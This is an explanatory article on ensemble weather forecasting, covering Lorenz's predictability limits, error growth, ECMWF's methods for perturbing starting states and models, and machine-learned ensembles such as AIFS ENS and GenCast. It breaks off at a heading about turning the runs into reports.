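# Ensemble forecasting as a way to report unpredictable outcomes, from weather and climate to AI plans

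## Why forecasters run a model many times

Ensemble forecasting is a way to predict systems, mainly the weather, whose exact future nobody can work out. A forecasting centre runs its computer model of the atmosphere dozens of times, from slightly different starting states or with slightly different versions of the model, and reports the range of results and how often each one occurs. The set of runs is called the ensemble, and each run is a member. If more than 25 mm of rain falls on a town on Thursday in 15 of 50 members, the forecast chance of that much rain is 30%, before any correction.

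Ensembles are now the core of forecasts for the coming week to the coming season at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states run jointly. Climate scientists use them to look decades ahead. People who review an AI system's plans face a similar problem, since they too must judge consequences that no one can calculate exactly.

### A forecast from an estimated start

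A weather model holds the atmosphere as a long list of numbers: temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points on a grid that covers the globe at many heights. The laws of physics give the rate at which each number is changing, given the others. The computer multiplies each rate by a short time step, adds the result to the current value, and so arrives at the state a few minutes later. Then it repeats the calculation from there. In symbols, the simplest version is

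X(next) = X(now) + F(X(now)) × Δt

where X is the whole list, F the rates of change and Δt the time step. The lead time is how far ahead the forecast has got.

This procedure has no randomness, so the same starting state, which meteorologists call the initial conditions, always gives the same forecast. But the initial conditions are an estimate, because observations have large gaps, especially over the southern oceans. The centre fills those gaps partly from its own previous forecast.

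In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed why a slightly wrong start matters so much. A system with a finite number of variables that stay within bounds must eventually come back very close to an earlier state. If neighbouring states stayed close together from then on, the system would repeat its past. Apart from its daily and yearly cycles, the weather does not seem to repeat, so neighbouring states must drift apart. Two atmospheres that no instrument could distinguish will therefore eventually have quite different weather. The theorem did not establish how long this takes. Lorenz wrote that, as far as the theorem showed, it could be a few days or a few centuries.

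To watch the drift happen he solved three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. The solution circles one point for a while, then crosses over and circles another, in no regular order. Lorenz noticed that each peak in one of the variables almost fixes the height of the next peak, and he idealised the relation as a rule for a number M between 0 and 1:

M(next) = 2M if M is below ½, and 2 − 2M if M is above ½

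Anyone can run this on a pocket calculator. Each step doubles a small error in M, so an error of one millionth grows to about half the range in 19 steps. After that, the calculated value is unrelated to the true one.

### How fast the error grows

The largest error a forecast can have is roughly the difference between two weather maps picked at random from the same season. If the error starts at 1% of that maximum and doubles every two days, it reaches that maximum after between six and seven doublings, or about 13 days. Spending a great deal of money on satellites to halve the starting error would extend the forecast by one doubling, or two days.

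Real errors grow more slowly as they get large. *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) describes this with the equation dE/dt = aE − bE², where E is the error, the first term makes small errors grow exponentially and the second brings the growth to a halt. If E is measured as a fraction of its maximum, E/(1 − E) doubles at a steady pace, rather than E itself. On this curve, the error in the example reaches only half its maximum by day 13, and the rest takes more than another week. The reduction in initial error needed to extend the forecast by a given number of days is almost the same as it would be if E itself kept doubling.

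| Starting error (share of maximum) | Day on which error reaches 50% of maximum | Day on which error reaches 95% of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 | 21.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 23.8 |
| 0.1% | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.01% | 26.6 | 35.1 |

Lorenz estimated the real doubling time from forecasts that ECMWF had already made for 100 days in the winter of 1980–81. For each date, the centre had ten forecasts, made one to ten days earlier. Two forecasts for the same date are in effect two slightly different starting states, and Lorenz measured how the gap between them widened, using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, a standard summary of the large-scale flow. The smallest typical gap, 25 metres, took about 3.5 days to double, and the gaps levelled off near 110 metres. The curve he fitted to the data implied a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors.

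Earlier estimates of the doubling time were longer: five days in a 1966 review and three days from a more detailed model in 1969. Lorenz noticed the trend and raised the possibility that the doubling time might keep shrinking as models became more realistic, which would make part of the gain from a better model illusory.

### A horizon that better data cannot move

Lorenz had already argued in 1969 that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however good the observations. This is a stronger claim than the table above makes, since the table allows any horizon given good enough observations. His argument rests on small features of the atmosphere changing faster than large ones. An error in the position of a thunderstorm doubles within hours or less, while an error in the position of a cyclone takes days to double.

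Lorenz (1975) explains in *Climatic Predictability* why even perfect measurements of the large-scale weather would leave a limit of "a few weeks" on predicting day-to-day weather. Observers would still miss the small scales, where errors reach full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, those errors would disturb the large scales by about one degree of temperature and one metre per second of wind. These new errors would then double about every three days, as if they had been there from the beginning.

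Finer instruments extend a forecast by less and less, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from the second-largest scale of motion to the largest, four days to spread from the third-largest to the second, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller scale. However small the scale on which the error starts, it reaches the largest in less than 16 days, because 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … never reaches 16. Each new generation of instruments resolves one more scale and adds half as much time as the last one did. In Lorenz's 1969 calculation, motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest scales for a few weeks.

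*The real butterfly effect*, a historical review, argues that Lorenz used "butterfly effect" to mean this finite barrier. Ordinary sensitivity to the starting state, as in the rule for M, is weaker, because a small enough starting error still guarantees a good forecast to any chosen date.

Lorenz's 1969 argument holds only if the small scales carry enough energy. If energy falls off steeply as the scales get smaller, the series no longer converges and the limit on predictability disappears. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to his model is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but stressed results for an energy spectrum typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that most of the initial error in ensembles for two winter storms was at the longest wavelengths, so large-scale errors may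 often spoil a forecast before errors at the smallest scales have time to spread to larger ones.

### Tests with machine-learned models

The usual figure for the limit is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges it. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of reconstructed past weather. Such a network lets researchers compute how every number in the starting state affects the later error. For 732 start times in 2020, they compared each forecast with what the atmosphere had done, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In 61 of these cases, which they tuned over 32 days, forecasts stayed above a common threshold for useful skill until day 27.5.

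This fit needs the weather of the following weeks as an input, so nobody can use it to forecast. It was meant to show that a model can follow the real atmosphere for a month from some starting states, which should be impossible if small-scale errors ruin every forecast within two weeks. But the adjusted starting states worked much less well in a second network, Pangu-Weather, where they reduced the error at day four by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the adjustment was evidently compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

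Vonich and Hakim's follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens their original interpretation. They left the starting state alone and tuned a small correction to the network, about 0.25% of its parameters. Ten-day error again fell by 86%. When they tuned both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, GraphCast's gain from the new starting state alone dropped from 79% to 31%. Allowing a separate correction for each day made the fit even closer, but they could not tell how much of it was real tracking of the atmosphere and how much was overfitting. They now describe their 30-day result as uncertain evidence for a longer predictability limit.

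What these networks learn is another reason for caution. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed none of the true system's rapid error growth. Networks given the full data reproduced that growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The official versions of Pangu-Weather show the same pattern, with the version that moves in 24-hour steps staying useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the one that moves in one-hour steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to run the weather backwards. It recovered the past with some skill for six and a half days, although friction and heat loss should make this practically impossible.

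So these models have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year and found that the stable ones remove noise added to their inputs, which is consistent with this. A model in which small errors fade cannot show how far small errors limit forecasts of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim can fairly reply that their forecasts tracked the real weather and not a simulated twin, but hindsight fitting is enough to explain that until someone rules it out. About two weeks remains the sensible working limit for forecasts of large-scale weather, since the estimates they cite from physics-based models range from about 15 days to a little over 20 in the tropics.

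### From one forecast to a distribution

The two-week limit is also an average. In some states of the atmosphere errors barely grow for a week, while in others they grow very quickly overnight. Tim Palmer, who led the development of ensembles at ECMWF, gives the storm of October 1987 as the notorious example in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system*. It struck southern England with hurricane-force gusts after forecasters had failed to predict it, even at lead times far shorter than two weeks. Palmer points out that even a warning that the forecast was unreliable would have been little use. People needed to know that a violent storm was possible.

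The idea of forecasting a range of possible outcomes is older than the means to do it. *Roots of ensemble forecasting* (Lewis, 2005) traces the first doubts about single forecasts to the British meteorologist Eric Eady in the early 1950s, when computer forecasting was beginning to work. Edward Epstein proposed a full alternative in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969). He kept the laws of the atmosphere deterministic but replaced the single starting state with a probability distribution over starting states. As the model moves each possible state forward in time, the probability moves with it, as dye moves with water. An equation for that movement gives the distribution at any later time.

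Nobody can solve the equation for a real weather model, so Epstein forecast summaries of the distribution, namely the means, variances and covariances of the model's variables (Lewis 2014, *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*). Even these are too many to calculate. Lorenz's 1982 study used 1,722 numbers to describe one quantity at one height. Those numbers have about 1.5 million variances and covariances, each with its own equation, and these equations depend on still higher-order terms.

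In 1974 Cecil Leith, an American atmospheric scientist, examined a method that needed less computation. Forecasters draw a few starting states at random from those the observations allow, run the ordinary model from each, and treat the results as a sample from Epstein's distribution. Averaging even a few runs removes most of the error that averaging can remove. Let σ² be the variance of the outcomes that are possible given what forecasters know. A single run has a mean squared error of 2σ², because the truth and the run each scatter around the same average. The average of m runs has a mean squared error of σ²(1 + 1/m), which is 1.125σ² for eight runs and never falls below σ². Estimating probabilities takes more runs than estimating averages, particularly for rare events, and Palmer puts the minimum at about 30.

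Practice lagged behind theory by almost two decades. ECMWF tried Leith's method in 1979, but it failed because the model quickly damped the random disturbances. Finding disturbances that grow became a research field of its own. The UK Met Office started a monthly ensemble of seven runs in November 1985. For the shorter range, ECMWF produced its first ensemble on 24 November 1992 (Barkmeijer, Källén and colleagues, 2013, *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF*). By ECMWF's account, regular operations began that December, and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction started at around the same time. The European ensemble had 33 members on a grid of about 210 km and ran three times a week. Palmer recalls that some at the centre had opposed it because they thought the computer time would be better used on the single best forecast.

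### What an ensemble cannot shortcut

Running a model many times takes a lot of computation, and for some processes there is a quicker way to find the outcome. An astronomer can compute an eclipse a century from now without stepping through every day in between. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, coined the term "computational irreducibility" for the opposite case, in which no method can find a process's outcome with much less work than running the process itself.

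Irreducibility is different from sensitivity to the starting state, as Lorenz's rule for M shows. After n steps, M is the distance between 2ⁿ times its starting value and the nearest even whole number, so it can be calculated without working through the steps in between. Yet M can't be predicted many steps ahead from a rounded starting value, because the formula also multiplies the rounding error by 2ⁿ. Conversely, a computer program may allow no shortcut, but anyone with an exact copy and enough time to run it can still predict its output perfectly.

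The weather seems to have both properties. According to Wolfram Science's *Chaos theory and turbulence*, the full equations of fluid flow are far from amenable to traditional mathematical analysis. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that no formula can replace step-by-step simulation. Machine-learned models offer a partial shortcut. Some advance the forecast 24 hours in one calculation, with a tiny fraction of the usual computing, by leaving out small-scale detail.

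An ensemble of fifty members takes fifty full runs of the model, because no member can skip a step. The extra runs give a different kind of answer, a proportion instead of a single outcome. If a thousand starting values of M are picked at random from a stretch only one thousandth wide, then after twenty applications of the rule they cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and about half of them lie above ½. After ten more applications about half still do, although they are no longer the same ones. The proportion doesn't depend on the digits that nobody measured, even though the final position of each value does.

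The climatology of a place and season describes how often different weather conditions occur there over the long run. If it rains on 30% of April days in a town, anyone can forecast a 30% chance of rain for any April day, years ahead, without a model. This makes climatology a natural baseline for judging an ensemble forecast. As the lead time grows, the ensemble's members spread out until they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen days of that season do, and the forecast no longer adds anything to climatology. On ECMWF's skill scale, a score of zero means that the ensemble does no better than long-term average conditions.

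Forecasters may be able to predict some things about the weather more than two weeks ahead. Lorenz pointed out in 1975 that sea-surface temperatures change slowly, and that if a warm patch of ocean makes some kinds of weather more frequent, forecasters can predict that change in frequency long after they can no longer predict individual days. He also noted that the weather under one ocean condition varies far more than the averages for two conditions differ, so a few runs of each can easily give a wrong idea of the difference. The long-run proportions may not be stable either. Lorenz called a system intransitive if it can settle into two or more sets of long-run statistics, and he did not know whether the atmosphere and ocean together form such a system.

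### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from chance in the world and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. A die about to be thrown has one chance in six of showing a four, and that uncertainty is, for practical purposes, aleatory. If the die has already landed under a cup, the chance is still one in six for anyone who can't see it, but the uncertainty is epistemic, and lifting the cup ends it.

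Weather ensembles mainly represent forecasters' ignorance of the atmosphere, which has only one true state at any given time. Lorenz's *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties* (2005) describes the ensemble as the states that one might believe to be the true one, given the errors of observation. Talagrand's *On some aspects of ensemble prediction* defines the target as the probability distribution of the future state given all the relevant information available. A 30% chance of rain therefore depends on what a particular centre knows. Another centre, with different instruments and a different model, may forecast 45% for the same town and day without either centre having made a mistake.

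The line between ignorance and chance is less firm than the dice example suggests. If Lorenz was right in 1969, no feasible network of instruments could remove our ignorance of the small scales, and beyond a few weeks a deterministic atmosphere would look random to every observer. Better observations would still improve forecasts for the next few days, but they wouldn't help predict the weather on a particular day three months away.

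Uncertainty about the model is harder to sample than uncertainty about the initial state. Talagrand counts uncertainty in both the dynamics and the initial state, but running one model from fifty starting points samples only the second. If the model cannot form a certain kind of storm, none of the fifty runs will contain one, and the runs may still agree closely. A narrow spread then means only that the outcome depends little on the differences the forecasters chose to put in.

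## How the set of runs is built

ECMWF's main ensemble in late 2026 has 50 members and a control run. All of them use a grid of about 9 km, forecast 15 days ahead and run twice a day. The control starts from the centre's best estimate of the atmosphere and uses the model without random changes. The members differ from the control only in the changes forecasters make to the starting state or the model. If these changes are too small, the range of forecasts is too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty, and if they are too large, the range is wider than it needs to be.

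### Why random noise gives too little spread

The simplest way to vary the starting state is to add a little random noise to every number in it, but most disturbances of the atmosphere shrink. Suppose a disturbance in a small model can point in 1,000 independent directions, and over two days it grows tenfold in ten of them and halves in the other 990. Random noise of size 1 has only 1% of its squared size in the growing directions, so after two days its size is about 1.1. A disturbance of the same initial size entirely in the growing directions reaches 10.

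The real error in a starting state contains more of the growing patterns than noise does because of how forecasters estimate that state. Several times a day, they correct a short forecast with new observations. Meteorologists call this data assimilation and the resulting estimate the analysis. As Buizza (2018) explains in *Introduction to the special issue on "25 years of ensemble forecasting"*, errors that tend to shrink fade between corrections, while any growing errors that the corrections don't fully remove grow again.

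ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives another reason to avoid plain noise. The model's state has about a billion dimensions, but an ensemble has only 50 members. If 50 noisy starts produce a small spread, the forecaster can't tell whether the weather is unusually predictable that day or the noise missed the directions in which the real error will grow.

How well noise works depends partly on the distance over which it varies. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a learned ensemble, also used noise to make an ensemble from GraphCast, an older network with no randomness of its own. Noise that varied smoothly over 1,200 km was surprisingly effective at longer lead times, although it did not depend on the day's weather. Noise that varied over 30 km gave significantly worse results.

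### Singular vectors

ECMWF searches for the growing disturbances directly. A singular vector is the small change to today's starting state that will grow most over a fixed period, which ECMWF sets at 48 hours. In symbols, it is the x that makes

size of Mx ÷ size of x

as large as possible, where M stands for what the model does to a small disturbance over those 48 hours. ECMWF measures size as energy, adding up contributions from wind, temperature and pressure. M depends on the day's weather, so the search starts afresh for each forecast. The second singular vector is the fastest grower among the disturbances at right angles to the first, and so on down the list.

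For example, suppose a disturbance has two components, (a, b), and becomes (a + 4b, b/2) after 48 hours. The disturbance (1, 0) doesn't change. The disturbance that grows fastest is (0.24, 0.97), which becomes (4.12, 0.49), 4.15 times as large. It also goes from nearly all b to nearly all a. In weather models too, the error that spoils the forecast on day two looks different from the error that started it.

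For a model with a billion numbers, M is too large to write down. Instead, the software runs a simplified version of the model forward for 48 hours, runs a companion version that traces the result back to the start, and repeats the round trip. Each trip amplifies the fast-growing patterns more than the others, until they stand out. ECMWF does this on a much coarser grid than the forecast uses. It obtains 50 patterns for each hemisphere outside the tropics, and five more for each of up to six areas around tropical cyclones.

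Each member then receives a random mixture of these patterns. The weights come from a bell curve, and forecasters adjust its width by trial until the ensemble spreads by about the right amount. The spread of ECMWF's forecasts is therefore partly a result of this tuning. Singular vectors also show only which errors would grow fastest, not whether today's observations left an error of that shape.

### Bred vectors

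The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) began with a cheaper method that needs only the ordinary model:

1. Add a small random disturbance to the analysis.
2. Run the model for some hours from both the disturbed and the undisturbed state.
3. Subtract one result from the other.
4. Shrink the difference back to the original size.
5. Add it to the next analysis, and repeat.

After a few days of this, little of the original noise remains, and the difference consists of whatever has been growing in the recent weather. The procedure imitates data assimilation, which also reduces errors at regular intervals and lets them grow in between.

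The two-number example shows how bred vectors differ from singular vectors. A disturbance that starts as the fastest grower is amplified 4.15 times in the first cycle, 1.46 times in the second and 1.16 times in the third. It settles at (1, 0), which doesn't grow at all. In the real atmosphere, M changes from day to day and bred vectors keep growing, but they represent what has grown up to now, while singular vectors represent what will grow next. ECMWF cites a comparison by Trevisan and colleagues (2001) on a simplified model of the atmosphere. When a small ensemble started from singular vectors had little spread, a large random ensemble usually did too. Small ensembles started from local Lyapunov vectors, which are closely related to bred vectors, were a much less reliable guide to the large ensemble's spread.

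### Repeating the estimate of the present

An ensemble of data assimilations, unlike either of these methods, uses the observations' error margins. ECMWF estimates the present state of the atmosphere 50 times, each time adding random changes to the model and random errors to the observations, as large as the errors it expects from the instruments. The 50 estimates differ most where the observations constrain them least. Canada's weather service began building its ensemble this way in 1995, and ECMWF has used the method for its starting states since June 2010.

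ECMWF adds singular-vector disturbances to these repeated estimates because its experiments indicate that the estimates don't yet cover every source of error. The estimates represent errors that have grown in the past, and the singular vectors add those likely to dominate from about day two.

Because the spread comes from two sources, a change to one can require an adjustment to the other. In November 2024 ECMWF moved its data assimilations from an 18 km grid to a 9 km one and changed the way it varies the model, and the 50 analyses spread further apart in most places. The centre cut the singular-vector disturbances by 15% in the same upgrade, according to *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025).

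Combining the parts can also produce starting states that could not occur. ECMWF shifts the 50 analyses so that they centre on its best analysis. If a member had a tropical cyclone in a slightly different place, the shift could give it a cyclone with two centres. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025), in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, show this in two members for Cyclone Freddy in February 2023. Since the upgrade went live on 12 May 2026, ECMWF has shifted only the large-scale patterns, so each member keeps its own small-scale detail.

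### Varying the model

ECMWF's first ensembles varied only the initial conditions. Studies at the time had shown that differences between two centres' forecasts usually came from their analyses (their estimates of the atmosphere's initial state) rather than their models. But models also introduce errors, mainly in processes too small for the grid, such as clouds and turbulence. Models estimate the combined effect of these processes on each grid box with formulas called parametrizations.

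In October 1998 ECMWF began to vary that combined effect. Its scheme, Stochastically Perturbed Parametrization Tendencies (SPPT), multiplies the total rate of change from all these formulas by 1 + r, where r is a random number between −1 and 1 that varies smoothly over the globe and in time. The same r applies to temperature, humidity and wind. Most of the variation in r has a scale of 500 km and six hours, with smaller contributions that last for days or weeks (Leutbecher 2016, *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties in the IFS*).

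SPPT increased the spread and made the forecasts more skilful, but it did not conserve water. Suppose the formulas remove 10 mm of water from a column of air and drop it as rain. With r = 0.5 the scheme removes 15 mm from the air, but only 10 mm reaches the ground as rain and the other 5 mm disappears. *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP* (Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows a forecast in which the discrepancy was in places almost as large as the rainfall itself. In 13-month runs SPPT made the model's average water vapour less accurate, and ECMWF believes the failure to conserve water was the reason. When ECMWF tested SPPT with new model physics on a 9 km grid, about one forecast in 500 crashed because the random changes produced much stronger vertical winds than before. Taking one condensation process out of the scheme solved the problem.

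On 12 November 2024, ECMWF replaced SPPT with Stochastically Perturbed Parametrizations (SPP). SPP varies 27 uncertain quantities in the model's formulas, such as how fast rain and snow fall or how quickly a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. The scientists who develop each formula chose the quantities. Each quantity has its own range of plausible values and its own random map, which changes over 3 to 30 days. Because the model calculates both the drying of the air and the rain from the same altered values, a member conserves water about as well as the control does. SPP can also change the height at which a cloud heats the air, whereas SPPT could only strengthen or weaken the heating as a whole.

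Two days ahead, the new scheme raised the spread of near-surface wind speed by about 25% but lowered spread higher up, outside the tropics, by 1–2%. Near-surface wind scores improved, but after the launch Haiden and colleagues reported that some members were giving "rather extreme scenarios". The May 2026 version draws the random numbers for surface winds from a narrower range, which reduced the spread of near-surface wind by 15%.

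The correction made the CRPS for these winds slightly worse. Polichtchouk and colleagues attribute most of this to a flaw in the test. A weather station measures wind at one point, while a model gives the average over a grid box, so the two differ even when the forecast is perfect. If the score ignores this difference, an ensemble with too much spread scores better than it should. Once they accounted for the difference, the old and new versions scored nearly the same on wind.

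Random changes can also shift a model's average. In some regions, the shift from SPPT had cancelled part of the model's existing bias. SPP stays closer to the unperturbed model, so some biases grew when ECMWF switched from SPPT to SPP. Leutbecher and colleagues still consider this an advantage because developers can now see the model's own errors more clearly.

From 2010 to 2018, ECMWF also added random energy to the wind in its main ensemble, to imitate energy passing from scales too small for the grid to larger ones. Buizza reports that ECMWF stopped doing this in the main ensemble because it brought no significant improvement and required about 2.5% more computation, although the centre's seasonal ensemble was still using it in 2018.

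### Pooling several centres

Changing SPP's 27 quantities cannot add a process that the model lacks. Another way to represent model error is to combine forecasts from models built by different people.

The main resource for studying ensembles from different centres is TIGGE, an archive that has collected their forecasts since October 2006 and now covers 13 centres. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes the archive's purpose as comparing the ensembles, correcting their systematic errors and testing whether combining them improves predictions. The forecasts become available after a 48-hour delay, so TIGGE is used for research, not for daily forecasting.

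In 2018 Buizza compared the ensembles of seven centres that together produced more than 500 forecasts a day. Each centre varied the starting conditions in its own way. The ensembles had between 14 and 50 members besides the control, and their grid spacing ranged from about 16 to 120 km. The Chinese and Brazilian ensembles didn't vary the model.

This variety is the reason for pooling, but it also makes pooling difficult. Buizza cites a 2008 comparison in which the best and worst ensembles were about three days apart in skill at predicting the large-scale flow five days ahead. If every member counts equally, weak models dilute strong ones, and centres with more members get more weight. Pooling ECMWF's 50 members with Brazil's 14, for example, gives ECMWF 78% of the weight. If one model always runs two degrees warmer than another, the difference adds spread unrelated to that day's weather.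 The TIGGE project therefore aimed to correct systematic errors as well as combine forecasts.

### Networks that learn to spread

The first machine-learned weather models gave single forecasts, and they worked poorly in ensembles because their developers trained them to minimise squared error. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two places, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is a half-strength storm in both. Such forecasts lose detail as they extend further ahead, and an ensemble of them has too little spread.

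ECMWF's solution is to train on members instead of single forecasts. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, ran two copies of the same network from the same past analysis, gave each copy different random numbers, and scored the pair with a version of the CRPS. At each grid point the penalty is essentially zero if the true value lies between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance from the true value to the nearer one. The average penalty is lowest when the members scatter as real outcomes do. If they scatter too narrowly, the truth often falls outside the pair, and if they scatter too widely, both often land far out on the same side of the truth, because their random numbers are independent.

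Under this score, if one member is exactly right, the other can take any value without penalty. Lang and colleagues fixed this by mixing in a small share of the ordinary CRPS.

At every six-hour step, the software adds randomness in the middle of the network by drawing new random numbers for each point of the internal grid. A small additional network converts these numbers into settings that rescale the values passing through the main layers. Training uses ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for 1979–2017, and then recent operational analyses.

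The resulting system, AIFS ENS, has run alongside the physical ensemble since July 2025. Both have 50 members and a control, but in AIFS ENS even the control contains random variation. ECMWF (2026) announced that a second version, which adds ocean wave forecasts, would launch on 12 May 2026.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, it starts with noise and refines it repeatedly, guided by the two most recent weather states, until the result is a plausible change in the weather. It adds this change to the current state and begins the next step with new noise. Thirty steps produce one 15-day member, and repeating the process with different noise produces another. Because of the repeated refinement, GenCast runs its network many times per step, whereas AIFS ENS runs its own network once. Google DeepMind has since also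 used CRPS training, in a system called FGN. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) tests FGN against GenCast.

GenCast and AIFS ENS both learned from data with a single starting state for each past date, so their internal noise has to represent uncertainty about the starting state as well as model error. Price and colleagues found that GenCast works fairly well even when all its members start from the same analysis. Beyond the shortest lead times, it did best when its starting states included disturbances from an ensemble of data assimilations. Adding smooth random noise to these disturbances generally made the forecasts worse.

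AIFS ENS uses the same disturbed starting states as the physical ensemble, and it has too much spread for several upper-air quantities. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, think the singular vectors are probably the cause, because ECMWF tuned them to match the physical model's errors, which are larger than the network's. Double counting may also contribute, since the network's own noise already covers part of the uncertainty in the starting state.

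### Where learned spread comes from

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that networks trained on squared error can lack the atmosphere's rapid error growth. The spread of a learned ensemble may therefore have no physical meaning. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, examined this in a small ensemble whose only randomness is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at every step. Dropout put most of its variation into the tropics, but over the next three days the spread in the large-scale flow grew 4.2-fold near 50°N and only 1.5-fold at the equator. The map of growth had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of where temperature contrasts help storms grow. Nothing in the training specified this pattern, so the network had evidently learned where disturbances grow. It is still unclear whether very small errors grow as fast in the network as in the real atmosphere.

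Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, measured how much of the spread comes from the starting state and how much from the model. They used Aardvark Weather, a network that forecasts directly from raw observations, and made seven versions of the starting state and seven random forecasts from each. The starting state accounted for 13% of the variance after one day and 4% after ten. When they withheld the most influential satellite instrument, the starting state's contribution rose by 66–84% over the first four days, but the total variance changed by no more than 4%, so a forecaster who looked only at the total spread would not have noticed that the instrument was missing.

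These percentages probably describe the network better than they describe the atmosphere. Its seven starting states had too little spread, and in physical forecasts, differences between starting states usually matter more than differences between models.

### What a learned ensemble costs

Cheon ranks physical ensembles among the largest computations in operational meteorology. Training the finer version of AIFS-CRPS took about seven days on 128 high-end graphics processors, but ECMWF has to train each version only once. The trained network produces a 15-day member in four minutes on one processor, so 51 members take about three and a half processor-hours. GenCast needs about eight minutes per member on one of Google's chips. Cheon's ensemble uses a much coarser grid. It took 2.7 processor-days to train and produces all 51 members in 69 seconds.

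The actual saving is smaller than these figures because AIFS ENS and GenCast start from analyses that ECMWF makes with its physical model, and were trained on such analyses. Aardvark Weather forecasts without these analyses, but it is still much less accurate than the physical ensemble, especially in the first days of a forecast.

| System | Members | Grid | How the start varies | How the model varies |
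|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical ensemble, 15 days | 50 + control | 9 km | Data assimilations and singular vectors | SPP |
| ECMWF physical ensemble, 46 days | 100 + control | 36 km | Data assimilations and singular vectors | SPP |
| AIFS ENS, first version | 50 + control | About 30 km | Starting states of the physical ensemble | Noise inside the network every 6 hours |
| GenCast, as tested in 2023 | 50 | About 30 km | Data assimilations | New noise to refine every 12 hours |
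| Sonny-ENS | 51 | About 170 km | Not at all | Dropout every 12 hours, in three networks |

### More members or a finer grid

A centre has about an hour to produce its forecast and a fixed amount of computing power. Halving the grid spacing gives four times as many grid points and usually requires time steps half as long, so each member needs about eight times as much computation. By this rule, 50 members at 9 km need about as much computation as 400 at 18 km or six at 4.5 km.

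Rare events require more members. If a flood has a 2% chance of happening, even a perfect ensemble of 50 independent members has a 36% chance of containing no flood. With 100 members, that chance falls to 13%.

Forecasting small, intense events requires a finer grid. Buizza notes that models represent weather realistically only at scales of at least five or six times their grid spacing, so a 9 km grid resolves features of roughly 50 km or larger. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. Both of ECMWF's ensembles gave early indications of an extreme event but underestimated the largest amounts. AIFS ENS underestimated them more, and Lang and Magnusson consider its coarser grid a likely factor. Running more members on the same grid would not have helped much.

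The best compromise depends on the lead time. After two weeks the fine detail is unpredictable, and forecasters need many members to find a weak signal among large random differences. In June 2023 ECMWF therefore separated its 46-day ensemble from the 15-day one, which let it double the longer ensemble from 50 to 100 members on a grid four times as coarse. By the same rule of thumb, all 101 of those runs together take about a tenth as much computing as running the whole 15-day ensemble once. Users can also combine the two sets into 150 members for the first 15 days. In 2018 Canada made a similar trade between tasks, using 256 members to estimate the present state of the atmosphere but only 21 to forecast from it.

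### Errors that all members share

Leith's formula for the error of an ensemble average assumes that the truth behaves like one more member. Suppose instead that every member has the same error b in addition to its own random error. The mean squared error of the average is then

b² + σ²(1 + 1/m)

where σ² is the variance of the members and m is how many there are. The spread reveals σ but not b. If b is 2 °C and σ is 1 °C, the typical error of the average is 2.24 °C with 50 members and still 2.24 °C with 5,000, while the spread suggests an error of about 1 °C.

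This happened in France during an early heatwave on 30 April 2025. ECMWF's physical ensemble predicted temperatures that were too low even one day ahead, when its members should have been close to the truth. It made similar errors in other warm spells that spring and early summer, and ECMWF was still looking for the cause in autumn 2025. AIFS ENS had predicted higher, more accurate temperatures from about seven days ahead. Forecasters could have taken the disagreement between the two systems as a warning, although it didn't show which was right. AIFS ENS also has errors that its members share, such as traces of rain in deserts and occasional false cold spells around the Red Sea.

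Comparing systems exposes an error only if the systems don't all have it. Weather centres exchange observations and know each other's methods, so their models can fail in similar ways. Learned ensembles may be even more alike. AIFS ENS, GenCast and Sonny-ENS were all trained on ERA5, so a fault in ERA5 can end up in every member of all three. Price and colleagues had so little confidence in ERA5's precipitation data that they left precipitation out of GenCast's main results.

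## How the runs become a report people can act on

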